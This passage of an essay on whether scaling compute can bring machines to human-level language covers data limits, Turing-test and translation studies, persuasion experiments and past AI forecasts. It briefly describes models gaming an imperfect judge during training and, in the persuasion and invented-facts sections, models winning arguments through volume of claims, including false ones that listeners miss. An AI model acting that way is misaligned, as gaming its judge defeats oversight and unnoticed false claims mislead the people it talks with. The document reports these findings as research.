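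Later discoveries could also lower the estimate of usable text. Developers now filter text aggressively. *The Data Exhaustion Limit*, by kube-dojo, lists FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens from which its makers selected only 1.3 trillion for their educational subset. If models need text of that standard, the usable stock is much smaller than the amount on the web.

The forecast period has begun, but the leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't easily tell how close they are to the limit. Progress would continue for a while after they reached it. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens and gain as much as they normally would from up to a hundred times more computing power, which is about three years of growth at the current rate. After that, progress would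 level off.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest thing to do with spare computing power is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained 400 models to find out how much this helps. They fitted the formula

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the best fit was about 15. The formula gives these values:

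| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Training on the same text four times works nearly as well as training once on four times as much text. In the largest test, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. After about 16 passes, the benefit fades quickly. We can't multiply the 300 trillion tokens by 16 to get a new limit, because that estimate already allows for some repetition.

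The formula is also too optimistic about heavy repetition. In it, extra passes can be useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same sentences too often starts to memorise them instead of learning patterns that help with new text, and its loss on new text goes up. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each further repeat does more damage than the last and that larger models overfit faster. They added a penalty for this to Hoffmann's formula, which in its simplest version is

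P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. The penalty changes how a developer should spend a fixed budget. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, Hoffmann's formula treats repeats as fresh text and suggests 700 million parameters and ten passes. The new one suggests 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and theirs had a loss of 2.88 against 3.02.

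### Unlimited computing power and a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could be made with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. With the usual settings, more passes over the data and more parameters each eventually made the model worse. Two changes fixed this. The first was much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking every parameter towards zero, so that a parameter stays large only if many examples support it. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Lovelace and colleagues later found that increasing weight decay tenfold reduced overfitting by about 70%.

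The other change was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Each model learns different patterns, so the average is better than any one of them. Banko and Brill tried something similar in 2001 by having different programs vote, which helped on small training sets but did little beyond a million words. Today's models have so many parameters that 200 million tokens is a small training set for them.

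| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Text the usual method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best result that Kim and colleagues measured came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Training those five models took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the amount Hoffmann's ratio implies for so little text. So computing power can replace text, but very inefficiently.

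Other researchers have since found further gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens in part of the training text, which makes memorising harder. Their *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* estimates that this was worth about 1.3 times as much text, on top of strong weight decay. Qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain from averaging models with 18 billion parameters in total, all trained on 100 million tokens, though this is the company's own figure.

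Some of the reported gains come from comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that when text is limited, diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, do better than models that predict the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion against 3.88, but it disappeared when they gave both kinds of model stronger weight decay. Kim and colleagues' most striking number, a 17.5-fold saving in text when training an existing model further on mathematics, has the same weakness. They compared their tuned method with another group's original settings, and using smaller batches accounted for a good part of the improvement.

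Kim and colleagues' formulas predict that the fivefold gain would hold for the largest models, but their experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, and the stock of public text is nearly 200,000 times that. If the gain is real and does hold, and the need for text grows 2.2-fold a year, it would postpone the shortage by about two years. That would help, but it wouldn't remove the objection, and a frontier developer couldn't afford to buy 10,000 times the usual computing power to get the gain.

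### Turning computing power into text

Developers can also use one model to write text for another. The first model can put the same fact in different words, which probably makes it easier for the next model to learn the fact and not just one wording of it. However, the first model can't add facts that weren't in the documents it was trained on.

Generated text has so far brought useful but modest gains. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewriting each web page up to 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times as much original text, but the benefit had almost stopped growing by 32 rewrites. Joining the rewritten versions into one long document, or lengthening the original with added explanations, raised the multiple to 1.80. According to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), training on generated text worked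 better than repeating the original text, and the advantage remained after later training on instructions. Generating the text took 19 to 27% of the total computation.

In many such experiments a large outside model does the rewriting, so some of the gain may come from what that model learned elsewhere. But this can't explain all of the gain. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model did much better than the first. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) cites a similar result for a model with 3 billion parameters. It also cites a study of generated mathematics text in which the benefit levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

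The mixture matters because a model's output contains its mistakes. Banko and Brill also ran into this problem when they trained ten copies of a program on a million words with known answers, then used the copies to label the rest of the text. They kept only the cases where all ten agreed, and in tests on four common pairs of words, unanimous answers were right 87% of the time. Accuracy on "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 83.4% as they added some of this text, then fell to 82.5% as they added more, because the program had no way to find out which labels were wrong. With the true answers for the whole billion words, accuracy reached 90.2%.

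### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming avoid this problem. A computer can generate a million arithmetic problems and calculate every answer, and it can check whether a program sorts a list correctly by running it. If a model gets a problem right in two of sixteen attempts, reinforcement learning can use those two solutions, which nobody had to write, and the fourteen wrong ones do no harm. More computing power means more attempts, so in these fields it does produce new material to learn from.

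Tasks like these resemble a game because a program can determine the result. But the model needs to succeed sometimes, since sixteen failed attempts give the training program nothing to reinforce. A program that checks only the final answer will also reward lucky guesses.

Most uses of language have no such checker. A program can count the lines of a sonnet and test whether they rhyme, but it can't check whether the poem is good or whether a letter of condolence will comfort its reader. A developer can have people judge the writing, which is slow and expensive, or use another model, whose mistakes then become part of the training, as happened in Banko and Brill's work. The more a developer trains against an imperfect judge, the more the model learns to produce whatever that judge rates highly.

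It therefore matters how much the gains from checkable tasks carry over to the rest of language, and the evidence is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to the training text could improve results on tests of ordinary language as much as doubling the text would, so training on one kind of text can help with another. But those models were learning to predict code that people had written, not to solve checkable tasks. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured doesn't settle the question, because its measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that generated data had reliably helped only in narrow fields like these. The rewriting experiments of 2026 extend the benefit to ordinary web text, though the gain is less than twofold. Models can keep improving at checkable tasks without more human writing, but human writing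 is still most of what they have to learn from for everything else.

### What a child manages with 100 million words

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children learn to talk from fewer than 100 million words. They estimate that language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, and still do worse than people on many tests. Llama 3 used more than 100,000 times as many words as a child.

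The BabyLM Challenge is a contest, started in 2023, to train the best language model on the amount of text that a child might hear. One track allows 100 million words and another allows 10 million. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winners among more than 30 entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the contest concentrates on grammar, so the result suggests only that a machine can learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child might hear. Those 100 million words don't contain much of the knowledge needed to understand what a mortgage is or how to comfort a friend.

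The experiments on unlimited computing power used 200 million tokens, or about 160 million words, which is roughly how many a child hears. Kim and colleagues estimate that even infinite computing power would make those tokens only as useful as about a billion. Llama 3 was trained on 15,000 times that billion. With current methods, then, extra computing power closes very little of the gap between machines and children.

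The comparison is unfair to machines in one way, because a child also sees, touches and hears things, and gets answers to questions. BabyLM has added tracks that let models learn from pictures and from interacting with a larger model. But children show that language can be learned without trillions of words. This supports the claim that machines will eventually match humans even if the supply of text stops growing, but it doesn't indicate when.

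### Languages with little written text

A shortage of English text is still mostly a forecast, but many other languages are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that after filtering, a large public collection of web text contained only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Punjabi is short of text even though it has over 100 million speakers.

If computing power were enough, a developer could make up for a shortage of text by training more on what exists. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with 100 million tokens of English. Compared with training a small model on the text once, using about 7,000 times as much computing power more than halved the loss. Extra power therefore helps a great deal at first, but the amount of text then limits further gains. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best possible model trained on 200 million tokens would typically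 give the right token a probability of about 4%. With unlimited text, their formulas predict 14 to 15%. More computing power can't close that gap unless the method changes. Punjabi has about half as much text as Kim and colleagues used.

These models learned from a small amount of English text, but a real Punjabi model doesn't have to learn from Punjabi alone. Developers train one model on many languages, so it can learn arithmetic or geography from English and use it in Punjabi. This should help least with what is particular to a language, such as its idioms, jokes and what counts as polite. Developers can't supplement English in the same way, because no other language has a much larger supply of text.

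## Do machines now match humans in language?

Whether machines match humans in language depends on the standard. As of late 2026, the best models can pass for a person in short typed chats. Across specific tasks, such as translation, they range from better than experts to clearly worse. The evidence is most mixed on whether they are as reliable as people and as quick to learn something new.

### Passing for a person

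In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell them apart. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Judges chatted with the person and the machine on a split screen for five minutes, then said which one they thought was human. A later version of the paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added fifteen-minute games.

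The table shows how often judges picked the machine. If they had been guessing, every figure would be about 50%.

| Machine | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, playing a character | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic instructions | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% | – |
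| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges weren't guessing at random, which would make any machine look human. The judges usually recognised ELIZA, so they could tell some machines from people. They could not distinguish the two models that were playing a character from people, and they chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four.

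The instructions made a large difference. In the basic version, the researchers told the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and gave it some recent news. The other version also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. One could object that the researchers did part of the machine's work. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a developer could train a model to behave this way without them. That seems right as far as passing the test goes. But the models had been told what the test was and still couldn't find a way to pass it without the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

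A machine could seem more human than a human because the judges were comparing each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk. GPT-4.5 was told to play a teenager who types in slang, which fits many people's idea of a human. The real people had no such instructions, and might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character.

The result doesn't seem to depend on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finnish. The researchers had expected judges to beat chance, but the judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The sample is so small that judges with a long-run accuracy of almost two-thirds could have scored this low by bad luck.

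Models have probably become harder to spot. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a language model. Players facing a model recognised it 60% of the time. The comparison is rough because these players had no human partner to judge the model against.

### What five minutes with a stranger leaves out

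The judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games asked few hard questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choice, they mostly mentioned style or the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a machine that answered every question correctly would have been easier to identify.

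The test measures how well a machine imitates a stranger making conversation. The judges were not experts, were not paid extra for correct answers, and could not practise with feedback. Messages were limited to 300 characters. Nobody had to explain a contract or remember what a friend said last month. A fifteen-minute conversation is a fairer trial than a five-minute one, but it takes colleagues months to find out whether they can rely on someone.

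A better judge can still find differences that ordinary judges might miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two written dialogues was between two people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

People can also usually recognize a machine when it speaks. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. The judges were too suspicious, misclassifying about 30% of the dialogues between two people, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Speech is relevant to the hardware argument because that argument implies that machines will converse as people do, and most human conversation is spoken.

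### Translation

Exams are a poor guide to the second standard. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, contains difficult questions that experts wrote, with checkable answers. Most fluent speakers would fail it. A high score shows that a model knows a lot about many subjects, but not that it uses language as well as people do. Translation is a better test because professionals do it and it mainly requires skill with language.

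Researchers sometimes claim that machine translation has reached the level of an ordinary bilingual person in languages with plenty of text. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual tests were too easy to show whether this was true. They asked speakers of 109 languages to submit passages that machines translate badly. Each contributor wrote a correct translation and one or more rules describing the mistake to look for. The organisers accepted a passage only if all but two of about ten systems broke a rule and a second speaker agreed that the mistake was serious and that an expert could avoid it.

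One passage reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A common Czech word for "nurse", *sestra*, implies a woman, and Google Translate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. A human translator worked out from "men's" that the nurses were men and chose another word. As with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, the translator has to supply a fact that the sentence doesn't state.

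On the 911 passages the organisers selected for scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed all the rules in about 42% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 32% and Google Translate in 2%. The human translations passed almost every time because contributors couldn't submit a passage without a translation that passed.

These scores don't mean that machines get most translations wrong, because the contributors were looking for failures and needed about ten attempts on average to find one that qualified. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a model fails on an ordinary email, but it does show that people can still find plenty of failures, including in English, German and Chinese.

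The usual ways of scoring translations would have missed this. When Zouhar and colleagues asked six language models to mark the same translations without giving them any rules, five gave GPT-5.6 Sol higher marks than the human translators. A claim of human parity based on those marks would be wrong for these passages, however convincing it looked. A model that misses the clue about the nurses when translating is likely to miss it again when marking.

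Human markers were imperfect too. Twenty-two bilingual annotators compared some of the translations before seeing the rules, and gave the human versions 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After they read the rules, the scores were 91 and 68. The annotators probably noticed real mistakes they had overlooked, but also began to care about details they had thought unimportant. A reader who can't check a translation against the original may never notice the difference.

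We know less about literary and long texts. A contributor's rule might require the translation to be a clever pun, and a model can identify that requirement and still fail to produce a pun. But the benchmark's passages average only 19 words. Zouhar and colleagues note that language models have partly solved the old difficulty of handling long inputs. But whether a translated novel keeps each character's voice for 400 pages is a harder question, and it can't be answered by testing single sentences.

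### Persuasion

Machines look much stronger at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI arguing for that policy, and rated their agreement again.

The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the models shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

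Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the models that had beaten them. A debater could reread an old conversation and see what the model would have written at any point. This coaching narrowed the gap only slightly. The models normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the model and the coached debaters did equally well.

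So the advantage came largely from volume. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, against about 12 for a restricted one, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. Faster hardware helps models produce text quickly, but even the restricted model tied with some of the best debaters in the world, so speed doesn't fully explain how good the models have become.

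The same pattern appeared when money was at stake. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21p.

The models won in typed conversations, but canvassers earn their living by talking to people. The effthe models had on political attitudes also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. And persuading people isn't the same as informing them, since the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

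### Invented facts

Users often complain that language models make things up, and the way the models are trained explains why. A model that learns to predict text learns what an answer usually looks like, even where it hasn't learned the answer. If asked for the birthday of an obscure poet, it can give a date in the right century without any sign that the date is a guess. Later training can make this worse if it gives full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

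When Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in their study's conversations, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Machines are therefore not always less truthful than people, although people who are paid to win an argument aren't a very high standard for honesty.

Because a model makes claims faster than a person, it also makes more false ones at the same error rate. The coached debaters made four or five checkable claims per conversation. If 5% of everyone's claims were false, a debater would make a false claim in about one conversation out of four, while an unrestricted model would make nearly two per conversation. The listeners wouldn't have noticed, because the share of false claims had almost no connection with whether they felt that their partner had lied.

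Fluent writing is a weaker sign of reliability than it used to be. When only people wrote fluently about medicine, a clear, confident paragraph about a drug was some evidence that the writer had studied it.

### Does fluent output show understanding?

In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues gave the models the contributors' rules (for example, that the nurses were men) before asking for a translation. The average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13%.

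The best argument that models understand what they write starts from the 90% figure. The models clearly had the vocabulary and grammar they needed. The passages were new, so the models couldn't have copied the translations, and they could apply a plain-language instruction to a sentence they had never seen. People also miss things until someone points them out, as the annotators' change of mind suggests. The language models that passed the Winograd schema test also resolved pronouns that require knowledge of the world. Anyone who denies that models understand anything has to explain each of these successes as a trick.

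Sceptics can point to the 13%. A person who understood the sentence about the nurses wouldn't need a hint, because understanding it includes noticing that they are men. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on visual puzzles, reports that the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for AI systems. It interprets this as a sign that the systems rely on surface features where people reason. If so, a model's success on a difficult question is weak evidence that it will get an easy one right, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide when to trust it.

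Bar-Hillel doubted that anyone could get a machine to draw the right inferences at the right time. Today's models do this far more often than he thought possible. In most of the failures that contributors found, the model had the knowledge but did not use it. This also happened in the Turing test, where GPT-4.5 could talk like a convincing teenager but had to be told that this would help.

Whatever understanding requires, the evidence suggests that the models have most of the knowledge they need to use language as well as people do, but apply it less reliably than a careful person would.

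### Learning a new game

Developers can test a machine's ability to learn by giving it something it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, does this with little language. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and people can solve every puzzle.

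*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level a machine completes by dividing the number of actions a good human player took by the number the machine took, and squaring the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1%. A machine that finds the answer only by trying everything therefore scores close to zero.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, although models at that level could already write competent essays on almost any subject. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%. Because of the squaring, 62.7% is closer to human performance than it sounds. A machine that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the person would get the same score.

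The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The standard score is the right one for comparing models because they all play under the same conditions. The higher score suggests that much of the remaining gap came from trouble keeping track of earlier events, which better software around the model could handle.

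This is strong evidence against thinking, as one might have in March, that language models could not learn unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence that they learn as people do. Each puzzle is small, whereas a person who starts a new job keeps learning for months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it loses what it worked out unless something stores its notes.

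The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% was also too fast for anyone to have predicted from hardware growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it only roughly doubles between March and September.

### What happens to Moravec's landscape?

The language models that first wrote fluently mostly played chess badly. They could explain an opening and then suggest an illegal move a few turns later, because a program can predict what people write about chess without tracking the board accurately. Their abilities didn't follow the order in Moravec's landscape, where rising computer power floods chess in the foothills before social interaction on the peaks. If every machine followed that order, a program that could hold a conversation would also play chess well.

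The language models that played chess badly weren't short of computing power, since Hippke's experiments suggest that even a 1994 PC could have played at Kasparov's level with the right program. A language model can get around its weakness by writing a chess program or using an existing one, but the skill then comes from searching a game tree, which doesn't depend on learning from text.

Moravec could reply that his water level stands for what all machines together can do. Read that way, his picture was fairly accurate. Machines beat the best human at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and passed for human in conversation in 2025, which is the order it suggests. He had also said that people and machines find different things hard, so the finding from the puzzle research would not have surprised him.

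But even then, other parts of Moravec's picture don't fit. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are games that people pick up without instructions, so machines should have mastered them long before essays. Moravec also placed locomotion and hand-eye coordination, along with social interaction, among the last skills machines would match. In 2023, as language models approached success at Turing's test, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like a real one, for example by building a dam like a beaver. No AI system was close to passing it.

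Skills don't seem to have a single order of difficulty for machines. How hard a skill is depends on how much computing it takes, what method the machine uses and what it can learn from. Moravec ranked skills by how much of the nervous system serves them, which put conversation near the top. Machines could converse before they could move like animals, partly because people had left trillions of words for a program to learn from but no comparable record of how they moved their hands and feet.

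## How have past predictions of this kind turned out?

Hsu's 2007 forecast about Go gave the right date but the wrong method. To score other forecasts fairly, we need to check separately whether the hardware arrived on time, whether the ability did, and whether it came from the method the forecaster described. A correct date does little to support the forecaster's argument if a different method produced the ability.

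### Turing's forecast for 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average judge, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it as the machine. He thought the computer would need to store about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

Turing didn't get this date from a hardware trend. He wanted about 6,000 times the storage of the Manchester computer, and he expected engineers to supply it. He thought they probably didn't need to make computers faster, since some of the parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw writing the program as the hard part. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people could write 10^9 digits in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He assumed the fifty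 years to calculate the number of people, so the calculation doesn't explain the date.

He hoped to avoid most of that writing by programming a "child machine" that could learn, and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. Experimenters would try one child machine after another to see which learned better.

Computers had the storage Turing predicted by the date he gave, and in 1997 ASCI Red had nearly 600 gigabytes of memory, almost 5,000 times his figure. The ability to pass as human came about 25 years later than he predicted. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 36% of five-minute games even when it had only basic instructions. Developers train language models much as Turing proposed, first on examples and then with rewards. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine.

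Turing's estimate of the hardware needed looks far too low. GPT-3's parameters take up 2,800 times the storage he allowed, and even ASCI Red was thousands of times too slow to train the model within a year. Somebody may yet write a much smaller program that fools 30% of judges. But computers matched the hardware Turing described decades before they had the ability he predicted.

### Simon's forecasts for 1967 and 1985

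In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Logic Theorist, a program they had written with a colleague, had encouraged them. *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes a run in which the program proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics, half of them in less than a minute each.

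Deep Blue beat Kasparov about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. It relied on brute force, whereas they wanted programs to search selectively, as people do. They didn't forecast hardware growth, but we can estimate how much their deadline would have required. Moravec rated the best program of 1956 at 800, so reaching 2,700 in ten years meant gaining 190 points a year. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, that power would have had to grow about sixfold a year for hardware alone to produce that gain. The computing power that chess programs used actually grew by 38% a year.

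Simon made a bolder prediction in 1965. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes his forecast that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Machines could not do all such work by 1985 and still cannot.

### Moravec's home computer

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the brain's computing power, before 2030. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. It does about 10^14 operations a second on 32-bit numbers, which is 100 million MIPS if we count each operation as an instruction. Adjusted for inflation, the price is close to the $1,000 at which Moravec thought machine brains would make economic sense.

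The card reaches this speed only on work that splits into thousands of parallel pieces. An ordinary processor with eight cores, each completing three instructions per clock cycle at 5 GHz, manages about 120,000 MIPS, nearly a thousand times less. Neural networks can be split this way, so it seems fair to count the card. But Moravec also expected a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, or 100 million megabytes. The card has about 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less than that.

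Moravec's forecast of speed left some room for error. Starting from the 500 MIPS that AI programs had in 1998, the target was between 17 and 18 doublings away. Doubling every year, as Moravec said computers were then doing, would have reached it by about 2016, and doubling every two years would have reached it in about 2033. The RTX 5090 reached it at a rate of one doubling every eighteen months. Moravec was less successful in predicting the technology. He expected components based on the interference of electron waves to start replacing transistors after about 2008, but chips still use them.

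We can't judge the most important part of his forecast yet, because he gave machines until around 2050 to match humans in everything. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions attributes to him a 1988 forecast of computers with "humanlike abilities by around 2010". If that quotation is accurate, the 1988 forecast was wrong.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains forecasts about hardware and language technology for specific years. For 2009, he expected a $1,000 computer to do about a trillion calculations a second. He also expected people to create most text by speaking to a computer and to commonly use telephones that translated between languages.

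Ray Kurzweil was right about the hardware he predicted for 2009. AMD sold a $299 graphics card in 2008 that did 1.2 trillion operations a second. But the language abilities he expected to come with that computing power had not arrived by 2009. People still typed most of what they wrote, and phones that translated speech came into wide use only in the following decade.

Ray Kurzweil's next hardware prediction was too early. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2020. The RTX 5090 graphics card does about a two-hundredth of that in 32-bit arithmetic, though lower-precision arithmetic would narrow the gap.

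*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book as one of its five cases. The paper concludes that experts are generally overconfident but that explicit models do better than expert judgement. This is a point in favour of forecasters like Moravec and Kurzweil, whose charts at least show other people what to check.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

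In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake of $20,000 will go to a charity, which depends on who wins. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, gives the rules:

- Three judges each exchange typed messages with one machine and three people, for two hours per conversation. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews.
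- The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four from least to most human. The machine's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the people.

This is much harder than fooling 30% of judges for five minutes. If each judge independently has a probability p of taking the machine for a human, the chance that at least two of the three do so is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At 30%, that is only 22%. If GPT-4.5 could keep up its 73% for two hours, its chance would be 82%, but it would still have to pass the ranking test. The rules also require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the machine has to pass.

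In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, perceptions and feelings is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. He concluded that a machine that learned from scanned books would lack this knowledge, and that a smart judge could expose the gap by asking about these subjects. He allowed that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win *Jeopardy!*, because those depend on recalling facts.

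Kapor was right about *Jeopardy!*, which Watson won in 2011 even though it could not hold a conversation. The results of short Turing tests count against his view that books lack tacit knowledge, since models trained mostly on text can talk convincingly about feelings they have never had. But the judges in those tests mostly made small talk, and Kapor was thinking of a judge determined to expose the machine.

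Kurzweil was relying on his plan to scan the brain and copy its design. He thought that scanners the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He expected a machine to read all human literature and millions of websites once it had basic language skills. Nobody has built the scanners or made today's language models by copying a brain. The reading did happen, but the models acquired their language skills from it instead of having them beforehand.

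Nobody has won the bet yet. In 2014 some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. More impressive machines have since led to headlines such as *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), but short tests don't meet the terms of the bet. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* (2026) reports that Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass by 2029 and thinks it may happen sooner.

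Other forecasters mostly expect Kurzweil to win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 the 525 who had answered gave it an 85% chance. A prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in July 2025. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet, declares Kurzweil the winner, so some traders may have had more doubts about the bet's procedure than about whether machines would be able to pass.

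### Did the sceptics do better?

Bar-Hillel gave no date when he claimed that no "imaginable" program could work out which kind of pen held the toy box, so his claim could be disproved at any time but never confirmed. It looked right for nearly sixty years, until language models made it hard to defend. He was right about the method of his day, since nobody has produced good general translation by entering facts and rules by hand. Someone who planned the next 25 years around Bar-Hillel's claim in 1960 would have done better than someone who believed Simon in 1965.

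Dreyfus did worse on games. He expected little progress in chess, but a program Richard Greenblatt wrote in 1966 soon beat him. Kurzweil reports that Dreyfus predicted machines would never match human skill in chess, which is unfair because Dreyfus thought the obstacle there was only practical. On language, he was right to expect the early progress to stall. His stronger claim, that digital computers couldn't cope with context, looks weak now that models usually can.

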